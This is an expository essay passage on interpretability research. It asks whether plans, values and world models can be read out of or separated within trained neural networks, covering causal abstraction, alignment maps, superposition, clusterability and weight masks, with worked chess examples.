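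They also tested the recovery in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tried, their trained agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth $n$. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

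*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. Without that limit, an agent could answer every bet by tossing a coin, and we could learn nothing from its answers. The bound for these agents is somewhat looser. With a hundred pushes and $\delta=0.2$, it allows an error of about 0.08 for the door, compared with 0.05 for an agent that does not act at random.

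He also shows that much simpler bets are enough. Suppose the robot acts optimally and would rather bet on the door staying shut three times running than on it opening once, but would rather bet on it opening once than on it staying shut four times running. Then $q\le(1-q)^3$ and $q\ge(1-q)^4$, so $q$ lies between about 0.28 and 0.32.

Cifuentes's extension of the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. After its first turn, the agent can move at random until it satisfies the goal, and it may never find out that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if slow success counted for less, and that it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent observes.

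### How the two results fit together

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer is given the environment and the policy and tries to infer the reward, which is inverse reinforcement learning. The experimenter with the door is given the policy and the goals and tries to infer the environment. Richens and colleagues describe their theorem, which addresses this problem, as the missing third direction alongside inverse reinforcement learning and planning, which derives a policy from an environment and a goal.

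The success condition also constrains the planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann leave open. A robot that always pursued the opposite of its instructions would turn left at $k=0$, and the experimenter would conclude that the door never opens. The experimenter can rule this out by checking whether the robot achieves the goals it receives. That check shows that the robot follows instructions, but not why. One robot might value obedience, and another might obey because people recharge obedient robots. Both would give the estimate 0.3, so the experiment could not distinguish their motives.

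A chess network like Leela's takes a position but no goal as input, so an experimenter cannot run this procedure on it. Language models do accept instructions, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which studies them, cites the theorem as proof that general agents need world models. It then explores two designs, one with a world model separate from the agent and one that unifies them. The theorem does not support one design over the other, since it concerns only what the policy determines. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table with the right first turn for each of the door bets would yield the same estimate without any search.

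An observer who can also read the agent's program may be able to learn more about its aims. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by losing. A program for winning money would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above one half. A program for flattering Bob would estimate the chance from his behaviour and call if it is below one half. Both programs call here, and an observer could tell them apart by reading the code if the variables mean what their names suggest, but the activations of a trained network have no such names.

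## Reading separate variables out of distributed activations

A trained network's activations are unlabeled, so researchers must first look for its variables, and there may not be any. Philosophers debated that possibility decades before anyone tried to edit a network's goals.

### The case against discrete beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain nothing that could count as a belief. Their first premise is that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Folk psychology also treats beliefs as having content and causing other beliefs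 and actions.

Discreteness also applies to the beliefs that cause a conclusion. Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used either belief or both, and according to everyday psychology there is a fact about which he used.

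The second premise is that certain networks have no such states. These networks spread information widely over their weights, their individual units don't represent anything in particular, and researchers offer them as models of thought itself, not of the hardware underneath. Ramsey and colleagues built a small example, Network A, with 16 input units, four hidden units, and one output unit. They trained it on 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas", until its output was above 0.9 for every true statement and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in the training set.

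Each answer from Network A depends on many weights, each of which contributes to many answers. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. They then trained Network B on the same statements plus "Fish have eggs". Network B's weights differ from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of it holds the extra statement, whereas a model that stores each statement as its own node would only gain a node.

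Finally, if such networks were the best account of human memory, nothing in that account could be identified with beliefs. Beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. Ramsey and colleagues do not argue that human memory works like Network A. But they say the argument extends to desires, and if so, it also bears on a chess-playing network. There would be no fact about whether the network's evaluation or its plan caused a given move.

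Two networks can differ in most of their weights and still compute the same intermediate quantities, which weakens the comparison of A with B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Laakso and Cottrell found strongly similar activation patterns in networks with different structures trained on the same task. It also describes Nicholas Shea's suggestion that content belongs to clusters of activation patterns, not to single patterns or units. Clusters can be compared across networks with different numbers of units.

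Ramsey and colleagues considered the objection that the networks might store the statements discretely in some hidden way. A word processor, for example, may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still erase that one sentence. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that finding such a hidden code in their networks would seriously undermine the argument, but said it was up to critics to show that one exists. They also considered the suggestion that a belief might be the activation pattern across the four hidden units when the network processes a statement. They replied that beliefs last for years, while a network has at most one activation pattern at a time.

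Forster and Saidel replied in 1994 with a model in which, they argued, distributed representations act as discrete causes. Ramsey answered that no feature of their model was both truly distributed and truly discrete. The dispute has returned with larger networks. *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* describes a 2025 proposal by the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers explain networks through attitudes such as beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence.

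### A plan and a value in two units

Ramsey's answer implies that a variable has to be either distributed or discrete. But it can be both, as in the earlier two-unit code for a score and a predicted reply. Let that code hold a plan $p$ (positive for an attack on the kingside, negative for the queenside) and the value $v$ of the position:

$$h_1=p+v,\qquad h_2=p-v.$$

In a position with $p=2$ and $v=3$, the activations are 5 and −1. The table shows the plan and the value that an experimenter would work out from the activations after ablating a unit (setting it to zero).

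| Intervention | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Recovered $p$ | Recovered $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ablate the first unit | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ablate the second unit | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Set $v$ to zero, keep $p$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Ablating either unit damages both variables, and ablating the first even turns a kingside attack into a queenside one. Someone who tested units one at a time would wrongly conclude that planning and evaluation are inseparable here. A change of basis to the half-sum and half-difference of the activations separates the two exactly. For example, adding 1 to the first unit and subtracting 1 from the second raises $v$ by 1 and leaves $p$ unchanged.

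Ramsey could reply that neither variable is distributed in the new coordinates. That is true, but it means that whether a variable is distributed depends on the choice of coordinates. There is some reason to treat individual units as the natural choice, since the rule that replaces negative results with zero acts on one unit at a time. A network could still use half-sums and half-differences throughout.

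The duration problem matters less for planning than for belief. The score of the current position and the line under consideration should change from move to move, so it is reasonable to look for them in activations. However, the standing rule that turns positions into scores is in the weights. Overwriting $v$ in one position changes one score, but making the network pursue a different goal still requires replacing the rule.

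Reading a variable from activations also doesn't prove that the network uses it. Suppose the next layer depends only on $h_1$. A probe, which is a small model trained to read information from activations, would recover $p$ and $v$ perfectly from the two units. But raising $v$ by 1 would have the same effect on the move as raising $p$ by 1, so the two would act as a single variable in the rest of the network.

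Some codes have no linear change of basis that works. Suppose the plan is an angle, the direction of the attack, and the value is a positive number that sets the length of the activation vector:

$$h_1=v\cos p,\qquad h_2=v\sin p.$$

Any linear readout has the form $ah_1+bh_2=v(a\cos p+b\sin p)$, where $v$ is the value and $p$ is the angle that encodes the plan, so it depends on both variables unless $a$ and $b$ are both zero. With $v=5$ and an angle of about 53°, the activations are (3, 4). If an experimenter tries to raise the value to 10 by copying the first activation from another position with activations (10, 0), the result is (10, 4). This has a length of 10.8 and an angle of 22°, so the value is slightly wrong and the plan has changed a lot. Doubling the length while keeping the angle fixed gives (6, 8), which has the right value and the same plan. The angle is undefined when the value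 is zero, so the plan can't be read from the activations there.

### More features than units

Both of these codes have as many units as variables. Networks often seem to encode more features than they have units, which researchers call superposition. Superposition works if only a few features are active at a time.

For example, a layer with two units could represent three features, such as a plan to attack the king, a lead in material and a trapped rook, as three directions 120° apart. To read a feature, one measures how far the activations point in its direction. If only the plan is active, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative readings with zero gives the right answer. If the plan and the material lead are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half strength. If all three are active at strength 1, the activations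 cancel out to (0, 0) and all three readings are zero.

Whether the plan and the material lead can be read separately then depends on how often they occur together. The code represents either one perfectly when it occurs alone, but the two interfere when they occur in the same position. No linear map can remove this interference, because two numbers cannot linearly encode three independent quantities.

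Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in small networks in 2022. Researchers have since tried to undo it in language models with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Most of this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that features correspond to directions or flat subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites a series of studies as strong evidence that networks also encode some concepts non-linearly, so codes like the one with length and angle are a practical concern.

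### Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping activations

To show that a network uses a variable, an experimenter has to change the variable and see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected. The theory behind such tests is causal abstraction, which sets out when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a detailed one. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose it as the foundation for explaining neural networks. They point out that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a network and, unlike people who study the weather or the brain, can set each activation exactly. But a human reader can't understand a network from a list of millions of activations. They also extend the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of units, which earlier versions could not handle.

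The central test is an interchange intervention. For example, it could test whether a small chess network scores move A, scores move B, and plays the one with the higher score.

1. The experimenter picks a layer and an alignment map $\phi$, a reversible function that translates the layer's activations into new coordinates. Some coordinates stand for the score of A, others for the score of B, and the remainder for everything else.
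2. The network processes a base position, in which A scores +1 and B scores 0, so it plays A. The experimenter records the activations.
3. The network processes a source position, in which A scores −2 and B scores −3. It plays A here too.
4. The experimenter translates both sets of activations with $\phi$, replaces the base position's coordinates for the score of A with those from the source position, and translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$.
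5. The rest of the network runs on the altered activations. The algorithm now has −2 for A and 0 for B, so it predicts B.

If the network switches to B, this is good evidence, because it plays A in both original positions, so copying an answer from either could not produce B. The experimenter repeats this with many pairs of positions. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

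With the plan-and-value code, $\phi$ maps the two activations to their half-sum, $p$, and half-difference, $v$. A base position with $p=2$ and $v=3$ has activations (5, −1), and a source position with $p=-1$ and $v=7$ has activations (6, −8). Replacing the base position's value with the source position's gives $p=2$ and $v=7$, and converting back to activations gives (9, −5). The experimenter then checks whether the network behaves as if it had the base position's plan and the source position's value.

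Researchers don't know $\phi$ in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Sutter and colleagues examine, fixes which coordinates belong to which variable and then trains $\phi$ to make the swapped runs match the algorithm's predictions. The usual version allows only linear maps that rotate or reflect the activations. Researchers take a map with high accuracy as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

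The swapped values all come from real inputs, so the test provides little evidence about the effects of more extreme changes, such as reversing every score.

### When every algorithm fits

The definition of causal abstraction does not require $\phi$ to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under five conditions, a network that solves a task is perfectly aligned with any algorithm for that task if $\phi$ is unrestricted.

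- The possible inputs are countable, like strings of text or digital images.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations (input-injectivity).
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it (output-surjectivity).
- The network has enough units and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same outputs as the algorithm on ordinary inputs.

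Sutter and colleagues think these conditions are mostly reasonable. They prove that transformers, the type of network behind language models, almost surely satisfy the second before training, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

To see why these conditions are enough, consider an algorithm with a single inner variable, a score. The map can use one set of coordinates for the score and another for a code that identifies the whole input, because no layer loses information. On an ordinary run, both sets describe the same position. After a swap, the score comes from one position and the code from another. If the two positions have different scores, no real input produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any unused activations, including some that make the network give the output the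 algorithm predicts. Output-surjectivity guarantees that such activations exist, and countability allows the map to be defined on these combinations one by one.

The theorem's fifth condition limits it to algorithms that behave like the network, so the common summary, "any network fits any algorithm", is too broad. Even so, with unrestricted maps, a perfect alignment exists for every algorithm that matches the network's outputs and is small enough to fit. Finding such an alignment therefore cannot settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as which of several planner-reward pairs is the right one.

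A memorised table of moves can be aligned in this way. Suppose a network stores moves for four positions using a single hidden unit, whose activation is 10, 20, 30 or 40 depending on the position. The network plays B if the activation is below 15 and A otherwise.

| Position | Ahead in material | King safe | Activation | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | 10 | B |
| 2 | no | yes | 20 | A |
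| 3 | yes | no | 30 | A |
| 4 | yes | yes | 40 | A |

One algorithm for this task checks whether the program is ahead in material and whether its king is safe, and plays A if either is true. With a map that translates 10 into (no, no), 20 into (no, yes) and so on, the algorithm has an interchange accuracy of 100%. For instance, replacing position 3's material variable with position 1's gives (no, no), which translates back to 10, and the network plays B as predicted.

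Another algorithm records whether the king is safe and whether the answers to the two questions agree. It plays B if they agree and the king is unsafe, and A otherwise. With a different map, it also has an accuracy of 100%. But the two algorithms make different predictions if the king is made unsafe in position 4. Under the first, the program is still ahead in material and plays A. Under the second, the answers still agree and the king is unsafe, so it plays B. The network's output matches both predictions, because the first map translates the edit into an activation of 30 and the second translates it into 10. There are therefore two answers to how this network would respond to a change in its evaluation, and nothing in the network favours either. Méloux and colleagues (2025), whom Sutter and colleagues cite, showed more generally that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network.

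In one set of experiments, Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights, using a task about names. After a text such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the person named first or second is the giver, and it outputs the other name. Only the models with 160 million weights or more learned the task. But with a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random.

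A random network has not learned to predict who should get the drink, but its activations still contain the text in scrambled form. The map is itself a trained network with up to eight layers, so it can compute the order of the names from those activations and then produce new activations that lead to the right output, which means the map implements most of the algorithm.

The results changed as the 410-million-weight model trained. It began to do the task at around step 3,000.

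| Alignment map | Interchange accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, 8 layers | Near perfect throughout, including at random weights |
| Non-linear, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, 1 or 2 layers | Becomes perfect as training advances |
| Linear | Close to perfect only in the fully trained model |

So the algorithm needs a simpler map as training proceeds, which suggests that the network does work that the map had to do before. This is the paper's most useful finding for anyone who still wants to do this kind of research. The pattern was less clear in the two smallest models, whose accuracy was lower after full training than at random weights. Sutter and colleagues suggest that these models' activations may have become harder for the map to use.

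Sutter and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small network that takes four items and reports whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. Linear maps found the proposed equality variables in the first layers but were much less accurate in the third, which might be read as evidence about where the network computes them. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers vanished. Accuracy on a random network was above 80%. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map for one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. They attribute this to the limited size of their map, because the item's identity does seem to be present in the activations. Training may fail to find a map even when a theorem shows that one exists.

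### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers have had a similar argument about computation in general. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed number of states, as long as the machine has no inputs or outputs. A rock's exact physical state never repeats, so if the machine is supposed to alternate between states A and B for seven minutes, one can define A as all the physical states the rock is in during the odd minutes and B as all those it is in during the even ones. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that to implement the machine, the rock would also have to follow the machine's rules if it had started in another state. He also required that if the machine's state has several parts, separate parts of the object correspond to them.

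Interchange interventions test counterfactuals, but they can still fail to exclude such rocks, because a researcher who is free to choose $\phi$ can decide which activations count as the counterfactual state. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts would block this. The strictest version of causal abstraction has a similar requirement, that each variable have its own set of units, with no overlap. But that version also rejects the plan-and-value code, which is why researchers relaxed it, and the difficulty is deciding how far to relax it.

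### Putting limits on the map

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. The proof does not apply to linear maps, and on the names task they succeed only once the model is trained. They can separate the two variables in the plan-and-value code but not in the four-position table, because no linear map can divide a single activation into two variables. They also fail on the code with length and angle, even if the next layer computes the length and the angle and uses them separately. Allowing only linear maps assumes that networks encode information linearly, and there is evidence against that as a general rule.

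Linear maps can also make a layer appear to carry a value to the output when it doesn't. Suppose $v$ is 0 or 1 and reaches the output by a route that bypasses the layer. In the layer itself, the first unit equals $v$ but nothing reads it, and the second unit, $h_2$, is always zero, so the layer normally contributes nothing to the output. The output is "good" if $v+2h_2$ is above 0.5. An experimenter takes a position with $v=0$ and swaps in the activations from a position with $v=1$, but only along the diagonal direction, in which both units increase equally. The activations change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Because the second unit is now active, $v+2h_2$ rises from 0 to 1 and the output becomes "good", as if the layer had carried $v$. The reverse swap also works.

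Critics call such results interpretability illusions. Sutter and colleagues list them among the problems of causal abstraction, though they note that other researchers have disputed some of these criticisms. They also mention earlier studies in which causal abstraction methods sometimes scored above chance on random networks. So a linear map with high accuracy is decent evidence that a variable exists and matters, but weaker evidence that the network normally uses it in that place.

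Another remedy is to allow all maps but penalise complex ones. The Pythia results support this, since a simpler map was enough once the model had learned the task. Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a powerful probe can learn to compute the answer itself. Their proposals included checking how much a probe can memorise, reporting accuracy together with complexity, and measuring description length. Sutter and colleagues say that the debate never reached a solution, and they see no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy for alignment maps either. If a linear map reaches 85% accuracy and an eight-layer map reaches 100%, the theory doesn't determine which result describes the network.

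Researchers could also require a map to succeed on inputs it was not trained on, but this would not exclude the maps that Sutter and colleagues trained. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and they describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, with no guarantee for new inputs. However, they measured the accuracy of their trained maps on held-out examples, and it still reached 100% for the random language models. A map that has learned to identify who is giving the drink can do so for new sentences of the same kind.

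Whether two variables are separable therefore depends on which maps are allowed. If every variable needs its own units, the plan-and-value code is not separable. Linear maps can separate it, but they fail on the code with length and angle. With unrestricted maps, even the table of four moves contains separate variables. Anyone who claims that a network's planning is separable from its values has to specify the class of maps, and the claim is more convincing if the same maps fail on a random network of the same design.

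## Looking for modules in trained networks

Researchers using an alignment map start from a proposed algorithm and look for it in a network's activations. They can also start from the network, divide it into parts, and then ask what each part does. Suppose a planning network searched with one group of units and evaluated positions with another. Connections should then be strong within each group and weak between the two, because only positions and scores have to pass between them. Researchers could find the two groups without any theory of how the network plans.

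The word "module" has a structural and a functional meaning. A structural module is a group of units that are strongly connected to each other and weakly connected to everything else. A functional module is a part that does a job of its own. In a hand-written chess program the two coincide, since the evaluation function is a separate block of code and the only code that scores positions. In trained networks they often do not coincide.

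### Cutting a network into clusters

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) measured structural modularity by treating a network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and every pair of units in adjacent layers is joined by a link whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, the nodes are channels, each holding one filter's output for the whole image. The method uses only the weights, so it needs no inputs and does not measure what any unit responds to.

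They score a division of the graph into $k$ groups by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\overline{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

$W(X_i,\overline{X_i})$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $X_i$. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the link strengths of every unit in the group, so a link between two members counts twice. A low n-cut means a good division. Dividing the n-cut by $k$ gives roughly the share of a group's link strength that crosses its boundary.

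Suppose a network has units $a$ and $b$ in one layer and $c$ and $d$ in the next. The weights are 4 from $a$ to $c$, 4 from $b$ to $d$, 1 from $a$ to $d$, and −1 from $b$ to $c$. Each unit then has a total link strength of 5, counting weights by absolute value.

| Division | Strength that crosses | Volume of each group | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a,c$ and $b,d$ | 2 | 10 | 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4 |
| $a,b$ and $c,d$ | 10 | 10 | 10/10 + 10/10 = 2 |

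Splitting the network by layer is the worst choice because every connection then runs between modules. Grouping each unit with the unit it connects to most strongly leaves a fifth of the total connection strength between modules.

A network with a thousand units has too many possible divisions to try them all, and finding the best one exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in general. Filan and colleagues approximate the best division with spectral clustering.

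1. They write the link strengths as a matrix $A$ and each unit's total strength on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute $L=D^{-1}(D-A)$.
2. They take the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to each unit, so every unit now has $k$ numbers.
3. A standard clustering algorithm, k-means, puts units with similar numbers in the same group.

In the four-unit network, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same entry for every unit. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector has entries of +1 for $a$ and $c$ and −1 for $b$ and $d$. These signs match the better division in the table.

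A low n-cut is still hard to interpret on its own, because any network with a few large weights and many small ones will have some good places to cut. Filan and colleagues therefore also cluster copies of the network whose weights they have randomly shuffled within each layer. Absolute clusterability is how low the network's own n-cut is, and relative clusterability is how low it is compared with the n-cuts of the shuffled copies.

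The four-unit network has a low n-cut, but not an unusually low one compared with shuffled versions of the same network. Its two strong and two weak links can be placed in six ways. Two of these allow an n-cut of 0.4, and the other four attach both strong links to the same unit, where the best possible n-cut is about 1.1. A third of all shuffles therefore do as well as the original, so its low n-cut is not evidence that anything organised the weights.

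### What the measurements found

Filan and colleagues divided every network into 12 clusters. If the links were unrelated to the clusters, about eleven-twelfths of the total link strength would run between clusters, and the n-cut would be near 11.

Filan and colleagues tested six networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but the margins were small. VGG-16 had an n-cut of 7.80 and its copies averaged 8.21, so about 65% of the link strength ran between clusters instead of 68%. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.13 and its copies averaged 4.19. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, which they credit to its modular architecture. Its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, so almost all of this clusterability came from the architecture and very little from where training put the weights.

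They trained a version of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, five times under each of ten schemes. Some schemes used dropout, which switches off random units during training. Others penalised large weights, with an L1 penalty on their absolute size or an L2 penalty on their squares. Half of the schemes ended with pruning, which deleted weights until only a tenth remained.

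| Training scheme | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.19 | 3.82 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout | 8.84 | 8.28 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout and L2 | 8.36 | 8.25 | 1 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Dropout and pruning | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, L2 and pruning | 6.14 | 7.99 | 4 of 5 |
| L1 alone or L2 alone, with or without pruning | 4.70 to 8.70 | 0.74 to 2.10 | 0 of 20 |

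Most of these networks were not clusterable by the relative measure, and some were much less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The plain network, for example, had more than twice the n-cut of its copies, so training had apparently spread the strong links more evenly than chance would. The exceptions combined the standard practice of dropout with pruning, which is not standard.

Results for smaller networks depended on the architecture. Filan and colleagues trained 40 fully connected networks on images of digits or clothing without L1 or L2 penalties, and each was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. This was rarely true of small convolutional networks trained on the same images in the same ways.

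An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found similarly mixed results using four clusters and 320 shuffles. It tested ten fully connected networks that were trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and then pruned. Five of the ten were less clusterable than all their shuffled copies, and only one was more clusterable than all of them. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable. The paper describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". With four clusters, the n-cuts were about 2, so about half of the link strength crossed a cluster boundary.

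Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they put two images side by side and used the last digit of the two digits' sum as the label. A network can then process each half separately and combine the results at the end. All 20 networks trained on such pairs of digits or clothing items were more clusterable than their shuffled copies, compared with 13 of 20 when both halves showed the same class. But their n-cuts were not consistently lower than those of the same-class networks.

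Another of their experiments counts against using clusterability as a sign that parts of a network do separate jobs. They trained fully connected networks on 3,000 images of random noise with random labels, which a network can only memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than all their shuffled copies, by about as much as networks trained on real images. Networks that failed to learn a larger random set showed no such structure. So clusterability develops along with learning, but it can develop in a network that has only memorised answers and has no search or evaluation to separate.

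All these networks classify images, and Filan and colleagues leave open whether their results hold in other domains. None of the modularity studies discussed after theirs measured a network with policy and value heads, so none gives a clusterability figure for AlphaZero or Leela. Leela's weights are public, so the figure could be calculated, though the method would have to be extended to the attention layers of its newer networks. Even a low n-cut would not show whether the clusters were related to search or evaluation.

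### Grouping units by what they do

A researcher can look for functional modules by grouping units that behave alike instead of units with strong links, but units can be alike in at least two ways, by the inputs that drive them or by their effects on the output. Suppose one unit in a chess network responds to an exposed king and raises the probability of attacking moves, a second responds to an exposed king and lowers the position's score, and a third responds to a trapped rook and lowers the score. Grouping by input puts the first two together, while grouping by effect puts the second and third together.

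*Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compared two ways of grouping units. Units are similar upstream if they respond to inputs in similar ways, for example if their activations rise and fall together across a set of images. They are similar downstream if changes to them have similar effects on the network's output or error. The paper used four measures of each kind of similarity.

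They then searched for the grouping with the highest modularity score $Q$, which is the share of total similarity that falls inside groups minus the share expected there by chance. For example, if four units formed two pairs, with 90% of the similarity inside the pairs and 50% expected by chance, $Q$ would be 0.4.

Lange and colleagues applied this to 249 small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. The upstream measures grouped units in largely similar ways, as did the downstream measures, but there was very little agreement between the two families. This gap was only slightly smaller than in 500 untrained networks.

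In a planning network, the units that respond to good and bad positions may not be the units that change the score or the move. Which units belong to the evaluation may therefore depend on whether they are grouped by what they respond to or by what they affect. The work involved only small digit classifiers, so the size of the disagreement may not carry over, but the two groupings need not agree in any network.

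Lange and colleagues also found that dropout raised modularity more than the other forms of regularisation did, although they had expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters changed little. Their explanation is that the units within a cluster had become near-copies of one another, perhaps so that if dropout switched one off, another could supply the same information. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout made networks more clusterable in the work of Filan and colleagues. If so, the CIFAR-10 networks that were more clusterable than their shuffled copies were divided into groups of redundant units, which have little to do with modules in an engineer's sense.

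### Finding the weights for a job

Grouping units has a more basic limitation, because a unit can serve two jobs even when each weight leading into it serves only one. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, compare units to wires that only transmit information, while the weights do the computing. If one unit for a plan $p$ and one for a value $v$ feed two units that encode them as $h_1=p+v$ and $h_2=p-v$, all four links have strength 1. The lowest possible n-cut is 1, much worse than the 0.4 in the earlier example, although two of the four weights serve only the plan and the other two serve only the value.

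Csordás and colleagues look for the weights that a network needs for a particular part of its task. They train the network on the full task, freeze its weights, and then train a mask for that part. The mask either keeps each weight or sets it to zero. Training rewards good performance on the part and penalises keeping weights. The weights that remain form the module for that part. The mask cannot scale weights, because scaling could give the network a new function.

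Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so a mask might produce a function that the full network never used. Csordás and colleagues test for this with an inverted mask, which deletes the module and keeps everything else. If the network then fails at the module's task but still performs others, the full network depended on those weights for that task.

In one experiment, a network received two numbers and a signal to add or multiply them. The weights for the two operations overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When a feed-forward network kept only the addition weights, it tended to add even when the signal was for multiplication, so the addition module worked without the other weights. A recurrent network, one that processes its input over several steps, tended to give invalid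 answers in the same test, which suggests that the two operations were intertwined in its weights.

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs. A programmer would write one addition routine and call it twice. The table gives each network's accuracy on both sums after they deleted the weights its mask assigned to one sum.

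| Network | Deleted weights | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Feed-forward | those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| Recurrent | those for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| Recurrent | those for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice, in almost separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that ordinary networks tend to use different weights for different functions, but fail to reuse weights when the same function occurs in two places. They think routing is the obstacle. To reuse a module, a network must bring data from different places into the same format, using the same kind of weights that transform the data.

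The lack of reuse is a problem for a clean split in a planning network. A hand-written chess program calls one evaluation function on every position it reaches. A network that compares several lines of play within a single pass might instead learn a separate scoring procedure for each line or each depth. Each copy could be a well-defined module, but changing the network's evaluation would require finding and changing all the copies consistently. Some networks have layers that reuse weights by design, for example across the squares of a board, so the problem may be smaller there. One would have to test each network to see whether it duplicates its evaluation.

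Csordás and colleagues also found specialisation in image classifiers, although one might expect classes to share most of their features. They trained masks on CIFAR-10 with one class left out. Deleting the weights that only the missing class needed greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on the others. Networks without the airplane weights often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

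### Splitting the weights into sums

A mask can separate two jobs only if each weight serves one of them. Suppose the layer after the plan-and-value code triples the plan and passes the value on unchanged. Its weights form the matrix on the left:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1.5\\1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every weight on the left affects both the plan and the value, so no mask can remove one and keep the other. The two matrices on the right separate them. Given the activations $(p+v,\;p-v)$, the first returns $(3p,\,3p)$ and the second returns $(v,\,-v)$. Subtracting the second matrix from the weights removes the value from the output and leaves the plan's contribution unchanged.

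Parameter decomposition looks for sums like this. It writes a network's weights as a sum of components, rather than sorting units or weights into groups, and favors sums whose components are simple, with only a few mattering for any given input. Some such preference is needed because the matrix on the left equals infinitely many other sums. For example, it is also the sum of a matrix that holds its top row and one that holds its bottom row, which separates the two units but mixes the plan with the value. As with alignment maps, the result depends on what counts as simple.

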